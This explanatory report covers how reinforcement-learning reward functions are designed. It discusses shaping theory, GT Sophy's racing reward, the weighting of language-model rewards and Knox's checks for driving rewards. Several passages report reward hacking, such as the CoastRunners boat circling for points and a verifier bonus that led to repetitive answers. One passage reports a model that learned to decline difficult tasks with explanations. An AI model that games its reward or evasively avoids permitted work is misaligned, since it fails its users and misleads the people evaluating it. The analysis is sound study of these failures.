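# How Reward Functions Are Chosen: Intuition, Experiment and the Search for a Systematic Method

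## What a reward function is and what choosing one involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, for what happens. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, programs to play board games, simulated cars to drive and language models to solve mathematics problems. The training algorithm changes the system so that it earns more reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward, and it is usually the only statement of the designer's aims that the algorithm uses.

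Most designers choose that rule by experience and trial and error. They write a reward, train on it, watch the result and revise. Other researchers prefer to state the desired outcomes first, have a program search for a reward, or infer one from people's judgments. Many researchers have never had to choose a reward function because most research reports results on established benchmarks that come with one, as Roy (2024) points out in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a real application, however, the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds.

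### From rewards to returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, a table or function that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in one attempt. These terms also apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward often comes only once, when the answer is complete.

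One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and -3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Nothing about the job requires a rescue to count as much as three lost cans. A rescued robot gets its battery recharged, so with a small enough penalty, the best policy could be to search until the battery runs out and rely on being rescued.

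Training does not maximize the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards over the attempt, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 give a return of 2, although their plain sum is 12. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1. Because the environment or the policy usually involves chance, training maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories that a policy may produce.

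Individual reward values mean little without the discount factor γ and the rule for when an attempt ends. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape returns exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so there is no incentive to hurry. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside fixes this, as does a discount factor below 1. But adding 2 to each of those step rewards makes every step earn +1, and the best policy is then never to leave. In a discounted task that goes on forever, by contrast, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) without changing which policy is best.

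### The reward and the task metric

A designer judges the trained system by a task metric, a measure of how well it does the job, such as games won, collisions per thousand miles, or bugs fixed. The algorithm maximizes the reward, which need not be the same as the task metric. If the return and the task metric rank all policies in the same order, maximizing one maximizes the other. Otherwise, a better learning algorithm may produce a worse system.

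Part of the gap arises because the task metric is hard to write down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a measure of good driving would have to include: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody outside the car. The designer must quantify each of these and combine them into one number, and passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would not all combine them the same way.

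The gap also exists when the task metric is clear. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, and an untrained agent may hardly ever encounter it. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) describes an agent that must travel from point A to point B and earns 1 near B and 0 elsewhere. The best policy under this reward is the one the designer wants, but most early attempts earn nothing, and an algorithm cannot distinguish between them. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four options, an agent that picks at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

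So designers add rewards for signs of progress, which makes the reward dense. Following earlier work, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two purposes that reward then serves, which are to define the task and to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Sutton and Barto warn against mixing them. They write that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even at the cost of the game. They advise rewarding only the desired result and supplying hints elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

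### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning but do not measure the desired outcome. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of how it goes wrong. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, and the goal lies just beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward along the row, so a move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. Riding straight to the goal earns a total of 106 and ends the ride. Moving one step forward and one step back earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat this loop forever. With no discounting and no time limit, it can therefore earn more by looping than by reaching the goal.

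Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward its goal but did not penalize it for driving away. As a result, it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

The repair is to charge for the way back exactly what the way forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. The designer assigns to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is typically a guess at how promising that state is. On each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives

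r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward. Summing the added terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first of these terms also vanishes if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, or if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

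In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and 9 at the goal, leave the forward bonus at 3 but turn the move back into a loss of 4. The loop now costs 2, just as it did before anyone added a bonus. (The goal can keep a potential of 9 here because there is no discounting: every route that arrives gains the same 9.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, adding potential differences is the only change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal. The result concerns only which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it, and badly chosen potentials can slow learning, according to the MIT handout. The ideal potential of a state would be the highest return achievable from it, but a designer who knew that for every state would not need to train the agent, so in practice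 people guess. For a grid in which each move succeeds four times out of five, one of the potentials in Klassen's slides is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

More important here, the formula requires a reward, r, that somebody has already chosen. It is a safe way to add hints to that reward, but it doesn't help with choosing r.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a badly chosen r, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although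 its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behavior the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) later explained it as a shaping problem, in which the targets acted as progress bonuses that were not potential-based and so changed the best policy. This is right about the mechanism, which is the same as in the bicycle's loop, but it makes the remedy look easier than it was. The points were OpenAI's whole reward, not a bonus added to a sound reward for finishing, so somebody would first have had to write a correct r for a potential-based bonus to leave intact. The score could not have exposed the fault either, because the agent scored higher than people. Somebody had to watch the boat with the purpose of a race in mind.

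### Whether a reward always exists

The reward hypothesis, which goes back to Sutton, is the claim that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions under which this holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and proves that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, together with a suitable discount, can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: the preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, stay the same when both options are mixed with a common third one, and, for any option ranked between two others, treat some gamble between those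 two as equally good. Under the fifth, which concerns time, putting the same event before two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them by that event's discount factor, but may not otherwise change it.

Real goals can violate these conditions. Someone who cannot say how justice weighs against mercy violates the first. Abel and colleagues give a simpler example with two states and two actions, in which every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Suppose a reward function makes the three acceptable policies equally good and optimal. Then switching to the second action in either state alone does not lower the value, so switching in both does not lower it either, and the forbidden policy is also optimal. No ordinary reward function can rule out the forbidden policy unless the designer lets the acceptable policies differ in value.

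Such exceptions probably matter less to a working designer than another limitation, which is that the hypothesis covers whether a goal can be written as a reward but not how to write it. Both papers supply algorithms that construct a reward, but these need the full set of preferences or a list of the acceptable policies as input, and designers find those hard to state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that any fixed policy can be made optimal by a reward that gives +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But to write this reward, a designer must already know the right action in every state.

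### Four tests for a method

There is no agreed standard for when a method of choosing rewards counts as systematic. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, names three properties a reward should have: invariance, interpretability and informativeness (how much the reward helps the agent learn). But these are properties of a finished reward, and invariance as Ng and colleagues define it requires an original reward for comparison. The four tests below apply to the method that produces the reward. They are this report's own tests, not a published standard.

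1. Different designers who follow the method for the same task reach similar rewards. Similar has to mean that the rewards favor the same behavior, since the numbers can differ harmlessly. Sutton and Barto show that an agent can learn to balance a pole from +1 for every step the pole stays up or, with discounting, from −1 each time it falls.

2. The results carry over to new learning setups, that is, to other algorithms, other settings and other environments. A reward that works only with the algorithm its designer happened to use may owe its success to the algorithm.

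3. The designer can find errors before training, or at least apart from it. Knox and colleagues call for evaluating a reward independently of the algorithm that will optimize it. The usual practice, as they describe it from anecdote, is to train on candidate rewards and look at the policies that come out.

4. Something independent of the reward decides whether the reward is good, such as a task metric or the judgment of the people affected. Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure the degree to which a reward conforms to those people's interests.

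A method could pass most of these and still produce poor rewards. For example, any two designers would apply the rule "reward success and nothing else" in much the same way, and they could check the resulting reward on paper, but on a hard enough task the agent would learn nothing from it.

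## Choosing rewards by experience and trial

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. The designer lists what should rise or fall, such as distance covered, collisions or the length of an answer, writes a formula f for each item, and adds them up:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The weights w determine how much of one term offsets another. If a collision subtracts 5 from the reward and each meter of progress adds 0.1, one collision offsets 50 meters of progress. Designers who work by trial and error start from a guess or an earlier project's weights rather than deriving these trade-offs. When a trained policy does something that looks wrong, they change a weight or add a term.

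### A racing reward, term by term

GT Sophy is an agent that Sony built to race the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game for the PlayStation. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a "hand-tuned linear combination" of eight terms, computed ten times a second. They also explain what most of the terms were meant to fix.

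The main term rewards progress, measured as the meters the car has advanced along the track's center line since the last step. A more literal choice would have been a fixed penalty for every moment spent on the lap, which is Sutton and Barto's remedy for the robot that dawdles in a maze. Minimizing the total penalty is the same as minimizing lap time. But agents trained that way on the Maggiore track averaged more than 130 seconds a lap, compared with 114.47 seconds with the progress reward. This is likely because a fixed penalty gives an untrained agent no guidance, since a car creeping in the right direction is penalized as much each second as a car stuck against a wall.

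Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* points out that an agent rewarded for progress can gain time by cutting corners. The team therefore gave no reward for progress while the car was off course, and added a penalty that grew with the time spent off course and with the square of the speed. Without that penalty, the average lap on Maggiore rose to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps that stayed within the boundaries fell from 98 to 90 percent. On the Sarthe track, where cars exceed 300 kilometers an hour, squaring the speed made the penalty extremely large, so the team used the speed without squaring it. They also doubled the penalty there in two difficult chicanes (tight S-bends).

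A penalty for touching walls has the same form. The team added another penalty, for tires that slip sideways, because slipping makes a car hard to control, not because of any racing rule. They left this penalty out on Sarthe.

These terms were enough for driving alone. In traffic, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect progress without risking a crash. So the team added a passing bonus, which pays for every meter gained on a nearby opponent and charges for every meter lost. The symmetry follows the same idea as Ng and colleagues' potentials: an agent cannot profit by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. (The bonus is not exactly potential-based, since it ignores the discount factor and applies only to cars within 20 meters behind or 40 meters ahead.)

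Collisions were the hardest part because human stewards decide which contacts deserve a penalty, the rules are ambiguous, and the agent learns from the game only that contact occurred. The team tried penalties that assigned blame, but as it tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. It settled on a penalty for any collision, whoever caused it, and an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind, which grows with the square of the difference in speed. These penalties were not enough on Sarthe, and raising the general penalty made the agent timid. The team therefore added the eighth term on that track only, to penalize collisions that look like the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

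The reward has no term for winning the race, and the team judged that separately, with a lot of human labor. The team saved thousands of policies during training, filtered them by lap time and collisions, and tested those that passed on particular skills. A committee then studied the scores, plots and videos, and professional test drivers raced against the finalists. In July 2021 four human champions beat four copies of GT Sophy 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the rematch in October, 104 to 52. Between the two events, the team changed the training scenarios, the network, the opponents and, slightly, the reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in reward.

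One weakness remained after all this watching. The discount factor was 0.9896 per tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35 percent of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.2 percent. The agent therefore gained almost nothing from planning a pass two laps ahead. J. Christian Gerdes, who reviewed the paper and works on automated race cars, noticed that three copies of the agent fell back while running close together in the July races. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, he attributes this to judging the passing reward over too short a horizon. The published paper acknowledges that the agent takes the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent room to pass it back.

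### What language-model rewards are made of

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) groups the components of language-model rewards by where the judgment comes from. A reward model is a network trained on human or AI judgments, usually of which of two answers is better. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. A language model can also grade the answer directly, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Designers then add smaller terms for format, length or language.

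Rubrics also need weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a language model to write a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The model assigns each criterion to one of four categories defined by the designer (essential, important, optional or pitfall) and chooses a numerical weight for it.

More often, people set the reward values by hand. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, gives 0 to an answer in the wrong format and does not grade it further. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns another 0.9. Using one language throughout adds 0.1, and an answer that nears the maximum length loses up to 0.1. *FEVO* (2025), on a model for financial reasoning, gives −2.0 for a wrong format, −1.5 for a wrong answer and +2.0 for a correct one. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on visual puzzles with a reward of up to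 1 for accuracy plus 0.2 for format.

These look like three different opinions, but they are nearly the same. When each answer gets a single number, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive factor does not change which answers are better or by what proportion. The rewards are easier to compare if a badly formatted wrong answer counts as 0 and a well-formatted correct one as 1:

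| Reward | Wrong format and wrong answer | Right format, wrong answer | Both right | Middle value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| *FEVO* | −2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

The language terms of *Magistral* and *FEVO* also come out close, at 0.10 and 0.13. But *Magistral* and *FEVO* do not grade badly formatted answers, while under Xie and colleagues' formula a correct answer in the wrong format would still earn 1, far more than a well-formatted wrong answer.

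Designers may agree because experience leads them to the same choices, which would count in favor of relying on experience, or because they copy each other. *Magistral* acknowledges taking its length penalty from earlier work. The agreement also has limits. *SVR* (2026), which trains a model to check and refine its own answers, lists a coefficient of 0.4 for format and 1.0 for correctness.

Where they describe these rewards, *Magistral*, *FEVO* and Xie and colleagues all explain what each term is for, but none explains why it has the size it does. Mistral's team, for example, added the language bonus because its early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one answer. That is a good reason to add a bonus, but it doesn't explain why the bonus is 0.1. Xie and colleagues do report an ablation, an experiment that removes parts to see what they contribute, but it tests the choice of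 puzzles and not the weight on format. Training on all five puzzles raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over 13 benchmarks from 54.87 to 58.31, compared with 57.00 for the best single puzzle.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) gives a reason for its reward weights. It trains a model to answer questions in other languages from English documents. The reward has one term for the language of the answer and two related to its use of the evidence, each between 0 and 1. The designers started with equal weights, then cut the language weight to 0.5 to keep that term from dominating early training at the expense of the evidence terms. The explanation is plausible and specific, but the paper reports no comparison of 0.5 with other values.

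Papers also differ on how to penalize length. *Magistral* deducts reward only when an answer approaches the hard limit. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on reasoning about video, starts deducting at 1,596 tokens (word pieces) out of a maximum of 4,096. *MAGE* (2026), on agents that play games and carry out tasks, starts at half the maximum and deducts up to 1, where success earns 10 and failure −10. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) rewards answers for matching a target length, so answers that are too short also lose reward. There is probably no single correct length penalty, because some designers want to train the model to finish before a cutoff and others want answers that use less compute.

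A term's weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. Many of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. A term that gives every answer in the group the same score therefore has no effect, however large its weight. Suppose every answer scores 0.9 on a term with weight 1, while answers score either 0 or 1 on a term with weight 0.2. Only the second term affects which answers become more likely. *Distill Where the Student Goes*, for example, uses a length term worth up to 1, twice as much as its language term, but any answer under 3,500 characters gets the full length score, so the term doesn't distinguish between such answers.

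Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, build their method around this fact. Their model converts images of documents into text, and its reward has 34 terms, of which 12 are penalties for particular errors such as merging two tables. They adjust the weights according to how much each term varies between answers, so that less common page elements still count. They don't rescale the terms to vary equally, because that can give the penalties as much influence as the measures of quality they are meant to protect. They also test each term against correct transcriptions before training. This is the most deliberate weighting described here, and the model averaged 0.87 on four parts of a document-parsing benchmark, against 0.75 for the next-best system. But Rangapur and colleagues credit the result mainly to their data, so it is weak evidence of how well the weights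 work.

### The case for craft

One of the referees for the GT Sophy paper was unimpressed by how much human guidance the agent had needed, in the reward and elsewhere. The team replied that this was one of the project's lessons, since sportsmanship has no precise definition and systems that work closely with people will need human judgment to respect social norms. When asked how they had chosen their settings, they said they had mostly done it by hand or with limited searches, because each experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. They claimed only that the values they found were "sufficiently good", not that they were the best.

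The best argument for choosing rewards by trial is that designers often do not know what they want until they see something they don't want. GT Sophy's team could not have defined acceptable driving in advance, but stewards could recognize unacceptable driving when they saw it. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's blog post about extracting facts from military press releases, shows this on a smaller scale. The reference answers spell one Afghan province "paktya" in 197 places and "paktia" elsewhere, so an exact-match reward would penalize a correct answer for its spelling. The designer also has to decide whether inventing a value is worse than leaving a blank. The instruction to reward correct fields reveals neither problem. The post also relays examples from the company Shopify, whose model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead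 of attempting difficult tasks, and someone has to recognize such replies as evasion rather than modesty.

Practitioners also argue that context matters more than rules. Their best evidence comes from nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. For each new plasma shape they kept the same setup and made only minor adjustments to the reward. In one test the errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimeters in the plasma's shape, below the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters they considered reasonable aims. They also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, using a reward for keeping both in place while their currents rose. They think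 conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only with a great deal of engineering.

A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), describes an attempt to improve control of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. On a task in which the plasma passes through a series of shapes, training first on a general reward and then on one that emphasized the X-point cut the error in the X-point's location by 57 percent. Using the narrow reward from the start failed on this task, although an exacting reward did work from the start on a simpler one. A rule such as "reward exactly what you want to improve" would therefore have worked on only one of the two tasks.

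Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, find a similar dependence in language models. The effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, the data and the way the model samples its answers, so reported gains are hard to interpret and harder to reproduce. This gives the craft view only limited support, because if context makes general rules unreliable, it also makes a designer's experience unreliable. What a designer learned about rewards on the last project may have been true only because of that project's data.

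Designers choosing rewards by experience and trial have built an impressive record of working systems, and no theory of reward design yet has a comparable one. GT Sophy has had successors, including the agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), which races at champion level from images. But people publish the rewards that worked, and nobody knows how many equally experienced designers spent months adjusting weights and gave up. Without that number, the successes show that the method can work but not that it is efficient.

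Finally, theory supplies no numbers for the weights. Ng and colleagues' theorem identifies which additions are harmless, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a meter of progress. Rangapur and colleagues come closest to a formula, but theirs only helps a weight have its intended influence, which a designer still has to choose. Roy concludes from a survey of the alternatives that there is no universal solution and that designers must pick tools to suit each application. That is a fair description of current practice, but it doesn't imply that designers have to choose by feel.

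### Which advice has evidence behind it

Some of practitioners' advice rests on direct comparisons. One such comparison supports rewarding progress instead of penalizing time, at least for racing. GT Sophy's team trained agents both ways, with five random starts each. The team also showed that removing the passing bonus weakened the agent in races and that removing collision penalties made it more aggressive. The advice to train on a general reward before a narrow one has even better support, because the tokamak researchers checked that extra training alone did not explain the gain. They also saw signs that other errors grew slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

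These experiments have limits. A referee complained that GT Sophy's team had first used only three random starts per comparison, and the team replied that it could run five, but not enough to give the confidence everyone would like. A more important limit is that removing a term shows whether it is useful but not whether its weight should be 0.1 or 0.3, the choice designers most often make by intuition.

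Other advice comes with a reason, but its source reports no comparison to support it. The blog post recommends a gate that gives zero to any output a program cannot read, because grading such an output further is pointless. *When Rewards Disagree* recommends length penalties that grow gradually, on the grounds that an abrupt drop in reward makes training unstable. *Distill Where the Student Goes* recommends putting all terms on the same scale and starting with equal weights. This advice all sounds sensible, and designers lose little by trying it. But Xie and colleagues' model improved with a formula that has no gate, so a gate is not always necessary.

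Some advice conflicts. Degrave and colleagues write that a good reward is "minimally specified", so that the algorithm has the most freedom to find a solution. Rangapur and colleagues use 34 terms and present the size of the set as a strength. Both teams built something that works. A plasma controller with precise physical targets may need less guidance than a model that must reproduce every kind of table, but this is a guess, since neither team tested the other's approach.

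### Whether revising the reward changes the problem

A serious objection to choosing rewards by trial and error is that the reward is supposed to define the problem the algorithm solves. A designer who keeps rewriting the reward until the result looks good is changing the problem to fit the result. With enough freedom to change the reward, the procedure cannot fail, which makes its success meaningless.

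Defenders of choosing rewards by trial can reply that the objection treats two legitimate activities as one. The first is tuning a shaping term while the task stays fixed. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) distinguishes the reward function, which the designer establishes first, from the shaping that comes afterwards. Adjusting a shaping term is no more suspicious than adjusting the learning rate. The tokamak researchers' work on the X-point is close to this, since they measured success in centimeters, a measure that did not depend on the reward.

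The other legitimate activity is correcting the reward because watching the policy has changed the designer's view of the task. Mistral's mixed-language answers were coherent, and a verifier that checks only the final answer would have passed the correct ones. But the team decided that users would dislike them, and there was no good reason to keep the old reward just for consistency. A useful check is whether the designer would object to the behavior no matter who produced it, and a person who switched between three languages in one answer would annoy the same users. The objection does apply to a designer who drops a requirement because the agent cannot meet it and then reports success.

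The reply is sound but harder to apply than to state, because designers rarely record whether they are changing the task or the shaping. GT Sophy's off-course penalty is part of the task, since staying on the track is a rule of racing. Yet at Sarthe the team made the penalty depend less on speed because large values disrupted training, which is a reason to do with shaping. The project still had an independent check, because people who had not written the reward judged the result under rules the team could not edit.

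A separate measure of quality can do the same job, and sometimes shows that a revision was a mistake. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies models trained with a verifier that checks whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. The verifier doesn't check whether the text is a likely response to the request, so the researchers tested a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned a high probability. Judged by the bonus alone, the revision would have looked successful, because average probability per token rose from about 22 to 51 percent. But the answers also grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

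## Stating outcomes first: eight checks for a reward function

The researchers who tested the probability bonus discovered the mistake after training a model, when they evaluated it with a separate measure of quality. Others argue that the reward itself should be that kind of measure from the start. In their view, a reward defines the problem the algorithm has to solve, so it should score outcomes in the world and leave the algorithm to work out how to achieve them.

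### Outcomes and means

The advice to state outcomes first is old. Knox and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which recommends measuring performance "according to what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" instead of by how the designer thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto make the same point in their warning about the chess program that captures pieces.

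In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox compares three rewards for an agent that must reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The first gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives, so the return is the negative of the number of steps taken. The second gives 1 for every step toward the goal and 0 otherwise, which allows the same endless loop as the bonus in the bicycle example. The third gives 0 for a step toward the goal and −1 for any other step. It favors the right route only while the designer's beliefs about the route are correct. If somebody moves the goal, it penalizes the new best route, whereas the first reward still works.

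Knox calls a reward aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the person whose task it is. The definition doesn't mention learning, so a designer can test for misalignment with pen and paper. *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (Knox and MacGlashan, 2024) takes the same approach. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) builds on that paper and describes it as a set of methods for identifying misalignment, together with its common causes.

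Rewarding a means to an end can go wrong even when the reward is small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for a three-state example. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state and waits a long time for another chance.

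Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. One round then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer replaces the penalty for the intermediate state with a bonus of 2, to encourage the agent to go there, a round earns 102, or 1 per step. But an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. That agent never reaches the goal, and under the original reward it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. The proof covers only this small example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat a useful step toward it at will.

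GT Sophy seems to count against the outcomes-first view, because a time penalty measures the outcome of a race more directly than a progress reward but produced much slower laps. Knox's recommendation allows for such cases. The designer first writes an aligned reward without hints, then adds the hints as a separate function and plots both returns during training. If the return with hints keeps rising while the return without them falls, the agent is exploiting the hints. Progress in meters suits this method because distance along the track can serve as a potential, as Ng and colleagues define it.

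### The checks and the audit

Knox and colleagues turned this view into eight checks that a designer can apply to a finished reward function. In their 2021 preprint, failing any of the first four checks shows an error, and failing any of the last four is a warning that calls for a closer look. In the 2023 journal version, they moved missing attributes from the warnings to the errors.

| Check | What the designer looks for | A failure is |
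|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving, with no argument that they leave the best policy unchanged | an error |
| 2. Wrong preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way | an error |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A chance of disaster that the return makes worth taking and people would refuse | an error |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behavior in a trained policy that the reward encourages | an error |
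| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures | a warning in 2021, an error in 2023 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | a warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to improve an agent's performance | a warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an attempt | a warning |

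They then applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These were all the papers they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from venues that specialize in driving. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the authors. The nine rewards they could test numerically come from papers published from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe research from those years, not the cars now on the road.

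Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and another two arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the center of the lane, keep away from other vehicles, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Each of these behaviors is usually good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also penalizes a car that moves over to give an erratic driver more room.

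One objection is that terms for real outcomes also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues reply that if the weights are right, trading one real outcome against another can only improve the total, while trading a real outcome for a shaping bonus can make it worse. This is correct, but the check does not supply the right weights.

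Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten examined closely. None of these eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only Jaritz and colleagues described a harmful effect. Their reward kept the cars near the middle of the track, which made them take slower lines through bends.

### A crash compared with a parked car

The second check uses two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that could be tested gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

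In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 if it crashes, so a drive that covers all four and ends in a crash returns 3, while staying parked returns 0. One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. According to Knox and colleagues, it adds 1 for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the greatest possible collision damage. A drive that ends in a crash after 100 meters therefore returns about 100.

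One of the seven, the reward from Jaritz and colleagues, was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Without it, the count is six of eight. Knox and colleagues also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discount rewards in training. Omitting discounting probably makes the reward functions look better, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash late in a drive more than the reward for progress before it.

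### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a completed trip, a parked car and a crash correctly and still accept far too many crashes. Knox's example gives a completed trip a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash, the expected return from driving is

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

This is above zero, the return from staying parked, as long as q is below 1/6, meaning fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so training on this reward would favor driving it over leaving it parked.

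The general method takes three trajectories: a certain and safe one B, a bad result A of taking a risk, and a good result C. It then solves

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

for p, the chance of success at which the return is indifferent between the safe option and the gamble. Here G is the return and p is 5/6. To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometers per crash:

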